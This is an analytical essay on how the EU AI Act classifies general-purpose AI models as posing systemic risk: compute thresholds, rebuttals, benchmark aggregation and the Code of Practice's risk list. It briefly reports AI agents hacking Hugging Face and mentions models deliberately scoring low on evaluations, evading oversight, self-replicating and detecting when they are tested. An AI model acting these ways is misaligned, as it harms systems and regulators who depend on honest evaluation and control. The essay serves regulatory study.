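# Broad capability or hazardous capability: what the EU AI Act compares when it decides that a model poses systemic risk

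## What the Act compares, and why the basis of comparison matters

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties have begun to apply in stages since. The law covers AI systems, which are finished products such as chatbots or tools for sorting job applications, and it separately covers models, the trained networks on which many of these products run. According to a European Parliament briefing, *AI Act* (2025), the law regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

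The Act regulates general-purpose models most heavily when their capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The definition of these models does not specify which capabilities count. They could be broad ones, such as reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and coding, or ones that lead to grave harm, such as skill at breaking into computer networks. A model can be strong in one kind and weak in the other, in which case its legal status depends on which kind the regulator compares.

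### Which models the rules cover, and what classification changes

Article 3(63) of the Act, as published on the European Commission's online service desk, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream products. The definition excludes models that are still in research or prototyping and have not reached the market. The provider is the company or body that develops the model and places it on the EU market under its own name.

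That definition gives no numerical threshold, but the Commission offered one in its non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Under these guidelines, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that meets both criteria is still not general-purpose if its abilities are too narrow. One of the Commission's examples is a speech-transcription model that produces text and was trained with ten times the threshold compute, but does only one narrow task well. Only general-purpose models can be classed as posing systemic risk, so a narrow model is excluded however dangerous it is.

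Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the developers who build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model is classified as posing systemic risk, Article 55 also requires the provider to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it fail or misbehave), and to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. The provider must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. Open-source providers of such models lose their exemption from some of the documentation duties.

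Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions under Article 55.

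### Two definitions and the gap between them

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the ...". Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities ...". The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable damage to such things as public health, security and fundamental rights, and it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that other companies build on it.

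Article 3(64) compares a model's capabilities with those of the most advanced models but does not specify which capabilities to compare. Suppose the most advanced model on the market answers 80% of a set of reasoning questions correctly and completes 60% of a set of hacking exercises. Model X scores 82% on the questions and 35% on the exercises, while Model Y scores 55% and 63%. The wording of Article 3(64) is compatible with four answers about which of them has high-impact capabilities. If the basis is reasoning, only X qualifies, and if it is hacking, only Y does. If a model must at least match the most advanced model on everything, neither qualifies, and if matching it on anything is enough, both do.

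The basis of comparison matters even before a candidate is assessed, because it determines which model counts as "most advanced". The model that is best at mathematics may not be the best at hacking. Whoever chooses the basis therefore also chooses the reference model, whose score a candidate must reach.

Article 3(65) doesn't fill the gap, because it attaches the harms it mentions to high-impact capabilities, the term that Article 3(64) leaves unspecified. A reader can start with the models at the frontier of general ability and treat the grave risks that come with that ability as systemic, or start with systemic risks and compare models on the capabilities that produce them. Recital 111, an explanatory passage in the law's preamble, supports both readings. It traces systemic risks to "particularly high capabilities" without limiting their kind, and it also calls for thresholds and benchmarks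 that strongly predict a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk.

Specific hazards do matter after a model is classified. *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that providers of the most advanced models must address risks related to cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and fundamental rights. These duties apply once a model is in the class and don't determine whether it belongs there.

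### The routes into the class, and the way out

Article 51 classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it meets either of two conditions. Under paragraph 1(a), the model must have high-impact capabilities, as shown by "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including indicators and benchmarks. Under paragraph 1(b), the Commission must decide that the model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. The Commission can make this decision, called designation, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of experts that supports enforcement. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, the first of which is the number of parameters.

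In practice, the decision usually rests on a presumption about compute. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the Commission's indicative threshold for being general-purpose at all. Compute is a useful measure because it is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, and providers can estimate it without running any tests. But it doesn't show what a model was trained on. The same 10^25 operations could go into general web text or into data with a lot of material on software vulnerabilities, so as long as the presumption decides the case, nobody has to say which capabilities it stands for. The Commission's Guidelines call training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", though they do so when explaining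 the lower threshold. Its *General FAQ* calls the whole first route the "compute threshold condition", a narrower description than the text of Article 51(1)(a) supports.

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the first condition, or of learning that it will. It may submit a rebuttal with the notification, arguing that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its "specific characteristics". According to the FAQ, the provider can try to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced models, or that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason. The artificialintelligenceact.eu *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists benchmark results and scaling laws (formulas that predict performance from the size of the training run) as possible evidence.

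The duties still apply while the Commission considers the provider's argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end when it informs the provider. If the Commission rejects it, the duties are treated as having applied since the model crossed the compute threshold, according to the FAQ. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it current.

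Much of this process depends on what providers report about themselves. The Commission can designate a model it was not notified of, but only if it discovers the model by other means. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain object that the most demanding duties depend on self-declarations. They urge the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results.

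### When the choice of basis decides the outcome

The basis of comparison matters when the compute presumption is absent, contested or under revision. For many models it makes no difference. A model trained with far more than 10^25 floating-point operations that leads in both reasoning and hacking is classified as posing systemic risk on either basis, and a small model that trails in both is not.

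Suppose that model Y, which is good at hacking but mediocre at reasoning, was trained with 4 × 10^24 operations. No presumption applies, so the Commission would have to make a case for designation. Y's test scores would support that case if hazard-relevant capability counts, because Y has already passed the best model on the market in that respect, but not if only broad capability counts. Model X, trained with the same number of operations, would produce the opposite result.

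Above the compute threshold, the burden of proof moves to the provider, because under Article 52(3) a rebuttal fails if the provider cannot demonstrate its point. Suppose X was trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, and its provider argues that it trails badly on everything tied to grave harm. That rebuttal is serious and might succeed if the Act compares hazardous capability, but it is irrelevant if the Act compares broad capability, since X beats the reference model at reasoning. On a broad basis, the provider of an equally large model Y could show that Y lags on every ordinary benchmark and have a good claim to leave the class, even though Y has the best hacking score on the market. The unsettled basis of comparison is therefore a problem for the Commission below the threshold and for the provider above it, because that is where each bears the burden of proof.

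The compute threshold may also change. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds, and to add benchmarks and indicators, when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It would do so through delegated acts, which amend details of a law without a full legislative procedure. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the compute threshold reflected the technology of two and a half years earlier and that tens of models were likely to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25.

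Whether the Commission keeps the threshold or raises it, it still has to settle which capabilities to compare. If it keeps the threshold, more models will cross it while falling short of an advancing frontier, and more providers will have grounds to rebut the presumption of systemic risk. If it raises the threshold to, say, 10^26, every model between the old threshold and the new one will lose the presumption, and the Commission will have to judge the doubtful ones on their capabilities. It would also need a reason to choose 10^26 over 5 × 10^25. The natural reason is that models tend to reach parity with the frontier at about that size, but that claim has no clear meaning until someone specifies which capabilities are being compared.

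### What a test of each kind looks like

Broad capability is performance across many ordinary tasks. Testers measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a fixed scoring method. A typical item might be "How many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5?" A program can check the answer, 400, and the model's score is the share of such items it gets right. Testers use these items because success on a wide range of them is a sign of ability on tasks outside the test.

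Hazard-relevant capability is the ability to do, or to help a person do, things that lead to a named grave harm. For example, a tester might set up a practice server with a deliberate flaw, hide a random string of characters in a file on it, and give the model a command line on a neighbouring machine. The model passes if it reports the string. The task is harmless in itself, since security professionals train on such exercises, and it is also ordinary computing work. It is hazard-relevant because it belongs to a chain of steps that ends in an attack on a real network. For harms that cannot be tested this way, testers can measure uplift, which is how much more people achieve towards a harmful goal with the model than without it. They typically give two groups a harmless stand-in task, let one group use the model, and compare the results.

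Both kinds of test measure what a model can do. They don't measure its propensity, meaning what it tends to do. Suppose two models retrieve the hidden string equally often, but when asked to break into a named company, one refuses and the other starts work. These models differ in propensity despite having the same capability. Real harm usually requires both. According to Uuk's newsletter, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, warned that incidents like rogue OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, are likely to recur. Such an incident requires agents that are both able and inclined to break in.

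Article 3(64) is about capabilities alone, so on its wording a model's refusals do not bring it below the threshold. A provider could still try to raise propensity in a rebuttal, as one of the model's "specific characteristics". Refusals also make test results harder to interpret, because a model that refuses a task scores zero just as a model that cannot do it does, but only the second score is evidence about capability.

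### Three positions

One view is that the comparison should use broad capability, measured by a set of standard benchmarks, because the law regulates general-purpose models and the most serious risks come with general ability. Another is that it should use hazard-relevant capability, because the systemic-risk class exists to address the harms those abilities produce, and a high mathematics score does not in itself harm anyone. A combined view would use broad capability as the ordinary test, but hazard-relevant capability could also place a model in the class and would be checked whenever a provider tries to rebut the classification.

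How much these views differ in practice depends on how many models resemble X and Y. If hacking scores rose and fell with reasoning scores in every model, all three views would lead to much the same list of models with systemic risk, and the Commission could use whichever test was cheaper to run.

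## The case for comparing broad capability

The first argument for comparing broad capability is that Article 3(64), which defines high-impact capabilities, mentions no weapon, attack or other harm. By contrast, in the text on the European Commission's service desk, the definition of a "serious incident" in Article 3(49) covers deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law and serious harm to property or the environment. The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) also names harms. If the drafters had wanted the comparison to depend on particular dangers, they could have named them in Article 3(64) too.

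The phrase "most advanced general-purpose AI models" also supports comparing broad capability. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model by its generality and its ability to perform a wide range of tasks competently. The most advanced of these models are most naturally the ones that are most general and most competent across tasks. On this reading, a model with less broad capability is not more advanced just because it does better at one task.

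The order of the definitions is also an argument for comparing broad capability. Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, so a regulator has to know which capabilities are high-impact before it can say which risks are systemic. Recital 111, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, also traces the risks to the capabilities. If the regulator instead identified high-impact capabilities by whether they cause systemic risk, the definitions would be circular.

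Supporters of a hazard-based comparison can avoid this circularity by taking their hazards from another source, such as the list in recital 110, which includes biological and chemical weapons and offensive cyber capabilities. But they would then be adding to the text of Article 3(64), which the broad reading does not need to do. The legislature did not make this addition when it amended Article 3 in July through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It changed only the definition of a safety component and added two definitions of company size. This is weak evidence of intent, because the regulation was meant to simplify the law's implementation and the legislature may never have considered the question.

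These arguments show that the broad reading fits the text most naturally. They don't rule out the hazardous-capability reading, because Article 3(64) doesn't qualify the word "capabilities", and skill at hacking is a capability too.

### Classification as a first filter

Classification also comes before risk assessment. Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks only once their model has been classified as posing systemic risk. If classification required evidence of a specific hazard, it would depend on much of the information that the assessment is meant to produce.

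Heim and Koessler develop the general form of this argument in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They observe that regulators face a trade-off between measures that are easy to apply and measures that track risk closely, and they propose using both in sequence. A crude, easily applied measure should trigger inexpensive, revisable duties such as notification and testing, and a more precise measure should then determine which safeguards a provider must adopt. EU law already works this way elsewhere. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires a platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess its systemic risks, whether or not anyone has shown that it spreads harmful material.

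A filter of this kind can include a harmless model or miss a dangerous one, and the second mistake is worse. The provider of a harmless model has to carry out an unnecessary assessment and take some precautions it can later drop. But when the filter misses a dangerous model, its provider has no duty under Article 55 to look for the danger. This favours a test that doesn't depend on anyone having already identified the danger.

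Heim and Koessler, however, defend the use of compute, not benchmark scores. They consider capability evaluations unsuitable as a first filter for now because providers can run them only during or after training, small changes in a prompt's wording can shift the results, and providers can deliberately get low scores. Anyone who uses their argument to support a broad capability test therefore has to explain why these objections don't rule it out.

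Their own account of why compute works offers the best explanation. Training compute correlates with a model's loss (its error in predicting text), loss correlates with capabilities, and capabilities correlate with risk. Each correlation is imperfect and can introduce error. Broad capability comes later in this sequence than compute, so measuring it directly removes some of the error. The Commission can keep compute as the first filter and use capability scores only where compute doesn't settle the matter, such as when a model falls just below the threshold or a provider contests the presumption. By then the model usually exists and can be tested.

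A harder problem is that Article 55 also requires mitigation and security, which are heavy duties to impose on the basis of a crude filter. Heim and Koessler acknowledge this and offer two replies. The codes of practice can adjust the required safeguards to what evaluations find, and Article 52(2) lets a provider take its model out of the class by showing that the model poses no systemic risk.

The second reply is important because the filter becomes the final decision if a model has no way to leave the class. If the Commission compared broad capability at entry and considered nothing else in a rebuttal, a harmless model with excellent reasoning scores would stay in the class for as long as it kept up with the most advanced models. The filter argument supports using broad capability to decide which models enter the class, but not as the only test for whether they can leave.

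### Harms that nobody has listed

A hazard test can detect only the hazard it was designed for, but the AI Act's list of hazards is open-ended. Recital 110 states that systemic risks "include, but are not limited to" the harms it mentions, and that they increase with a model's capabilities and reach.

Suppose that in two years people start using models to flood courts and benefit offices with thousands of plausible, individually tailored claims, until the offices can no longer process genuine ones. No current test for weapons or hacking would have identified the models that made this possible. A broad set of benchmarks would have measured much of the ability required, which includes reading legislation, writing well, keeping track of facts and planning over many steps. Heim and Koessler similarly argue that attempts to estimate risk directly are liable to miss important scenarios, because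 there are so many possible ones and so little historical data. They also expect models beyond the current frontier to have dangerous capabilities that are hard to predict.

Broad capability may also increase risk because people use a more capable model more widely and rely on it more heavily, so its errors and biases affect more of them. Heim and Koessler give this as one reason for treating capability as a proxy for risk, but they add in a footnote that capable models can also be more accurate and more robust, which reduces the risk of failure. They think it is still unclear which effect is larger.

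This argument assumes that the unlisted harms depend on general ability rather than on some narrow skill. Researchers can check how closely general ability and hazardous capability go together for listed hazards, and there is evidence on that, but they can't yet do so for unlisted ones. Supporters can say only that a large share of harmful projects, like a large share of useful ones, consist of ordinary intellectual work.

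### Six benchmarks and how they were chosen

Supporters of the broad comparison also have a worked-out method. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) sets out how to turn a model's benchmark scores into a single number and compare it with a reference model's. It is one of six studies from a pool of 15 outside experts. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, coordinated the pool between September 2024 and June 2025, working closely with the AI Office. The Commission presented the studies in October 2025 as groundwork for implementing the Act, but the proposal represents its authors' views and not the Commission's.

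The proposal includes six benchmarks. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge with questions that offer ten possible answers. GPQA-diamond has questions that can each take a human expert more than half an hour. MATH-level-5 is the hardest of the five levels of a mathematics benchmark, and HumanEval tests basic programming. The other two require a model to act as an agent, using tools over many steps to complete a task. In SWE-bench Verified, the model has to fix real faults reported in open-source software, and in MLE-bench it has to complete machine-learning engineering tasks. Both are expensive to run, so the proposal uses only part of each, including 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

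Hobbhahn and colleagues chose these benchmarks by several criteria, which they expect an expert group to apply in future:

- Researchers and developers should generally accept the benchmark. Signs of this include more than 100 citations, use in companies' own comparisons of frontier models, and a focus on general capabilities instead of specific failure modes or propensities.
- It should measure general capabilities or add a skill that the rest of the set doesn't cover.
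- It should still separate the best models. The authors treat a benchmark as saturated once the top three models are within one percentage point of its ceiling.
- It should be public, at least if providers are to test their own models, although the authority may add hidden questions to catch cheating.
- It should be affordable, which they put at roughly $1,000 and three days' work for one skilled person.

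The first criterion's preference for general capabilities tilts the set away from hazard tests. But the paper presents it as one possible indicator and leaves the regulator to decide whether to apply it.

Several of the six have since become much less useful for comparing frontier models. Hobbhahn and colleagues suspected in 2025 that HumanEval was saturated and MMLU-Pro nearly so, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends replacing that benchmark. The best score on it had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 16% of all tasks, so a score of 80.9% was already close to the practical ceiling. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems and solutions in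 training.

### From six scores to one number

Combining the scores takes care, because ten points on an easy benchmark may mean less than ten points on a hard one. Hobbhahn and colleagues use principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique for finding the main pattern in a table of numbers. They take the idea from Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), who found that three components account for 97% of the variation in language models' benchmark results.

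The method starts with a table that has one row per model and one column per benchmark. For each benchmark, the regulator calculates the average score and the spread, then converts every score to its distance above or below the average, measured in units of spread.

One can picture each model as a point in a space with one dimension per benchmark. If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, the points form a long, narrow cloud. Principal component analysis finds the line along which the cloud is longest, which is the first principal component. A model's position along that line is its overall score, and the authors interpret it as general capability. In symbols, if *x* is a model's score on a benchmark, *m* the average, *s* the spread and *p* the weight of that benchmark in the first component, then

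Score = sum over all benchmarks of *p* × (*x* − *m*) / *s*

Once the regulator has fixed the averages, spreads and weights, the formula reduces to a multiplier for each benchmark and one constant. The paper's calculation covers 33 models and the first four benchmarks, leaving out the two that require agents. A model's score is 3.27 times its GPQA-diamond result, plus 2.60 times its MMLU-Pro result, plus 2.30 times its MATH-level-5 result, plus 1.98 times its HumanEval result, minus 5.25.

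A model with average results scores zero. GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier because models' results on it vary least, so each point counts for more. Relative to the spread of results, the four benchmarks contribute almost equally, between 23% and 26% each.

OpenAI's GPT-4o serves as the reference model purely for illustration. Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, ranked immediately below it, so the pair is a good example of how the formula treats a close case.

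| Benchmark | Multiplier | GPT-4o: result | GPT-4o: points | Mistral Large: result | Mistral Large: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.735 | 1.911 | 0.697 | 1.812 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.439 | 1.436 | 0.419 | 1.370 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 0.476 | 1.095 | 0.556 | 1.279 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.902 | 1.786 | 0.866 | 1.715 |
| Constant | | | −5.250 | | −5.250 |
| **Score** | | | **0.98** | | **0.93** |

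With unrounded multipliers, the reported figures are 0.993 and 0.942. Mistral Large falls 0.051 short of the threshold, although it beats GPT-4o by eight percentage points in mathematics. Another 1.6 points on GPQA-diamond would have brought it to parity.

The result also depends on HumanEval, the benchmark described in the paper as possibly saturated. Without it, and with the other three multipliers unchanged, Mistral Large finishes ahead by 4.46 points to 4.44, excluding the constant. A simple average of the three remaining results also puts Mistral Large ahead. A regulator would sensibly retire a saturated benchmark, but doing so here would have changed which of the two models counted as more advanced.

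### How much weight the ranking can bear

The first component accounted for 69% of the variation between the 33 models, the second for 18% and the third for 6%. If the four benchmarks had been unrelated, the first would have accounted for about a quarter. The benchmarks clearly share a common factor, and it is reasonable to summarise it in one number. But that number leaves out nearly a third of the variation, which is where models that are strong in some areas and weak in others show up.

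Hobbhahn and colleagues tested how stable the ranking was by altering the data and comparing the new ranking with the original. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was between 0.91 and 0.93 when they removed one benchmark at a time, and between 0.80 and 0.88 when they removed two. It averaged 0.98 when they removed 20 of the 33 models at random, and was 0.97 when they added random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points to the results.

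These are good figures for the whole ranking. With 33 models there are 528 pairs, and a tau of 0.97 means that only about nine of them change order. But a legal threshold depends on the few pairs that straddle it. Going by the formula's multipliers, the same 2.5 points of noise would put Mistral Large above GPT-4o roughly two times in five. The paper describes noise of that size as large, and careful testing should keep it smaller. Even so, the method is much better at telling strong models from weak ones than at deciding which side of the threshold a borderline model falls on.

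The table also contains some plain errors, which the authors acknowledge in general terms, describing the exercise as a proof of concept. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, came third from the bottom, at −2.658, because it kept running out of its text allowance before it gave an answer. DeepSeek-V3, from the same company, came fifth. The table gives Llama 2 7B, a small and much older model, 73% for mathematics, well above GPT-4o, and 8% for knowledge. Rows like these were also used to calculate the weights, so the 69% is a rough figure.

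DeepSeek-R1's result matters beyond the statistics because a badly run test can make a capable model score as low as a weak one, which would suit a provider that wants to avoid classification. The proposal tries to prevent this by prescribing test conditions. On the question-based benchmarks, models must reason step by step before answering and are given no worked examples. For most of these benchmarks, testers average three runs. If the authority uses the same methods as the provider and gets a substantially better result, the authority's result prevails.

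Another argument for comparing broad capability is that providers have a reputation to protect. Companies use these benchmarks to advertise their models, so a deliberately low score would make the product look poor to customers. This is a real advantage, though it is smaller for a company that sells mainly outside the EU and could publish one set of results there and submit another to EU regulators.

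### The reference model, the tiers and the updates

The formula ranks models, but the threshold depends on which model is chosen as the reference. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave that choice to the enforcement authority, which is to take legal, policy and risk considerations into account. GPT-4o ranked ninth of the 33 models, so with GPT-4o as the reference, nine models count as having high-impact capabilities, including GPT-4o itself. With OpenAI's o1-preview, which ranked second, only two would qualify. Hobbhahn and colleagues noted that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic choice than GPT-4o.

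Article 3(64) refers to the most advanced "models" in the plural, which allows the authority to treat them as a group and draw the line at the bottom of it, as the proposal does. The Article doesn't specify how large the group is, so the authority can consider risk when deciding where to draw the line, even if no hazard test contributes to the score.

To save providers unnecessary work, the proposal applies the tests in tiers. Models that score below 65% on MMLU-Pro are excluded. Those that pass take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with minimum scores of 40% and 45%. Only the models that remain take the other benchmarks and receive an overall score. The percentages are illustrative, but they can be applied to the 33 models in the proposal's table. MMLU-Pro alone removes 19 of them. The second tier removes three more, assuming a model must pass both tests. The overall score then excludes two,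 Mistral Large and Amazon's Nova Pro. The nine models left are the same nine that score at least as high as GPT-4o in the full ranking, so on these figures testing in tiers does not change the result.

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend revising the benchmarks, the threshold and the test instructions every six months. The threshold then rises as the frontier advances. This fits Heim and Koessler's view that Article 3(64) refers to a moving group of models, because a legislature that meant the frontier on a particular date would have named the date. A drawback is that a model can leave the class merely because its competitors have improved, even though it is no less dangerous.

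The paper also limits its proposal to identifying high-impact capabilities in the sense of Article 3(64), and leaves open whether it is a suitable "technical tool or methodology" for classification under Article 51. It acknowledges that nobody has fully shown what the components mean, and that the results depend on a changing population of models and benchmarks. It also warns that a benchmark set is only as general as its contents, so mathematics tests alone would not be enough, and coding tests would be of no use for assessing biological capabilities.

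### A scale that does not depend on the competition

Another of the six studies, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), offers a way to measure broad ability that doesn't depend on which models are compared. Burden and colleagues object to averaging benchmark accuracies because benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how often a guess succeeds. Standardising the scores, as Hobbhahn and colleagues do, corrects for part of this, but only relative to the models in the table.

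Burden and colleagues start from the tasks instead. They choose four domains of ability: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. A language model uses rubrics checked by human reviewers to rate how much each test question demands in each domain. A model's ability in a domain is the level of demand at which the model succeeds half the time. Testers can replace old questions with harder ones and keep the same scale, so saturation is less of a problem.

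On this scale, GPT-4o averages 3.90 and OpenAI's o1 averages 5.33. A small 14-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen, which DeepSeek trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, averages 4.13. If GPT-4o were the reference model, this small model would have high-impact capabilities. So even when people agree to compare broad capability, the choice of measure can determine which models are in the class.

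Burden and colleagues designed their framework for the earlier question of whether a model is general-purpose under Article 3(63), and they set no threshold. The Commission could still use their scale to compare a candidate model with a reference model, but it would have to justify that use separately.

### The missing hazard test

The obvious objection to the proposed set is that none of its six benchmarks directly tests for a hazardous capability, such as helping someone make a weapon. The class exists to control systemic risks, so this seems a strange way to decide which models belong in it.

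Part of the reply is that the omission follows from the law's two steps, in which classification identifies the most advanced models and Article 55 then requires their providers to test for dangers. Vanschoren, one of the three authors, covers safety benchmarks in a separate study for the same collection.

The objection also overstates how harmless the benchmarks are. Recital 110 lists models "training other models" among the risks that international approaches have identified, and MLE-bench tests the engineering skills this requires. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can find and repair faults in unfamiliar software, which takes much the same skills as finding faults to exploit. Unfortunately, these are the two benchmarks the worked example omits, so performance on them does not count in the published formula.

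A hazard test added to the set would be one of seven benchmarks of roughly equal weight, so it would account for only about a seventh of the overall score. Model Y from the earlier example, which leads the market in hacking but is mediocre at nearly everything else, would still fall well short of the reference model. A single overall score is meant to reward broad strength, so it will always rate a model like Y poorly.

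Supporters of the broad comparison can answer that the Commission may still designate such a model under Article 51(1)(b), which covers capabilities or an impact "equivalent" to high-impact capabilities. That works only if the Commission may count hacking ability as equivalent to broad ability, which would mean comparing hazardous capability. Supporters who reject that step must accept that Y stays outside the class and argue that models like it are rare enough, or that other laws control them well enough, for the gap to be tolerable.

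## The case for comparing hazardous capability

Supporters of a hazard comparison think the systemic-risk class exists for models like Model Y, which is better at hacking than any other model on the market. A broad comparison leaves Model Y outside the class but includes Model X, whose provider must then look for systemic risks in a model that stands out mainly for reasoning well.

The main argument for comparing hazardous capability rests on the purpose of the duties that come with classification, which is to find systemic risks, limit them and respond when something goes wrong. On this view, a high mathematics score matters only as a sign that a model may also be dangerous, and a regulator that can test for danger directly has no reason to rely on that score.

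The term "high-impact capabilities", defined in Article 3(64), also slightly supports comparing hazardous capability, because a capability's impact depends on what it leads to, not on how many subjects it covers. This argument has limited force, since a legal definition normally takes precedence over the ordinary meaning of the term it defines. But this definition leaves open which capabilities count, and lawyers commonly settle such questions by looking at the defined term and the purpose of the law.

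### The harms in recital 110 and the Code of Practice

Supporters of this view can draw on the list of dangers that the legislature included in recital 110. Recitals aren't binding by themselves, but courts use them to interpret unclear provisions. The text on the AI Act Service Desk begins with broad kinds of damage: major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health and safety, harm to democratic processes and to public and economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It then gives a longer list of risks that "international approaches" have identified, starting with intentional misuse and unintended problems of control.

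The Code of Practice, a voluntary code of July 2025 on how providers can meet the Act's duties, narrows this list. Under its part on systemic risk, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which independent experts drafted, every signatory must assess four "specified" risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier for malicious people to obtain or much more destructive.
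- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Signatories must also consider risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and decide which are systemic for their model. Some of the harms in recital 110 are covered only by this second requirement.

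| Risk in recital 110 | Treatment in the Code |
|---|---|
| Lower barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Specified risk |
| Offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | Specified risk |
| Unintended problems of control, where a model departs from human intent | Specified risk, as loss of control |
| Models that copy themselves or train other models | Part of loss of control |
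| Disinformation that threatens democratic values | Partly covered by harmful manipulation |
| Models that control physical systems or interfere with critical infrastructure | Cyberattacks on infrastructure come under cyber offence, and control of physical systems is a listed capability |
| Harmful bias and discrimination | Not specified, but providers must consider it |
| Harm to privacy | Not specified, but providers must consider it |
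| A chain reaction that affects up to a whole city, field of activity or community | A characteristic that providers weigh when they decide whether a risk is systemic |

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) drew a different list from the same recital for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, a survey of 76 experts about safety measures. Their list also has four risks: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and bias and discrimination. Only the third appears on both lists under the same heading. The law doesn't specify which hazards to compare, so a regulator that compares hazardous capability has to choose them.

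Article 3(64) compares capabilities, which is a good reason to choose something like the Code's four specified risks. Some of the harms in recital 110 don't come from a capability. A model that marks down job applicants because of their names does so because of a tendency, and it would be odd to ask whether its discrimination "matches or exceeds" that of the most advanced models. The Code lists discriminatory bias separately, as a propensity. For each of the four specified risks, providers must define measurable levels of risk in terms of what the model can do. For other risks, they may use different criteria if such levels are unsuitable.

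The Code also lists fourteen capabilities that can be sources of systemic risk. Half of them point fairly directly at harm or loss of control:

- offensive cyber capabilities
- help with weapons
- capabilities that could seriously and persistently infringe fundamental rights
- manipulation, persuasion and deception
- evading human oversight
- self-replication and self-improvement
- a model's ability to reason about itself, including whether someone is testing it

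Customers pay for the other seven: working autonomously, learning new tasks, long-term planning, automating AI research, handling several kinds of media, using tools, and controlling physical systems. Comparing models on all fourteen would largely mean comparing their broad capability. Supporters of a hazard comparison would do better to start from the four risks and identify the abilities each one depends on.

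The Code lets signatories compare a model's hazardous capability with that of a reference model, which takes far less work than a full risk assessment. They may skip some of the Code's requirements, such as independent external evaluation, if their model is "similarly safe or safer" than the reference model. One condition is that it scores no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks of general capabilities and of capabilities specific to the risk in question. The full assessment also requires providers to develop risk scenarios and estimate the probability and severity of harm. The Code applies only to models already in the class, so it can't be used to decide which models belong there, but this comparison does answer the objection that a regulator can't consider hazards at the classification stage without carrying out the whole risk assessment first.

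### Whether high capability is enough

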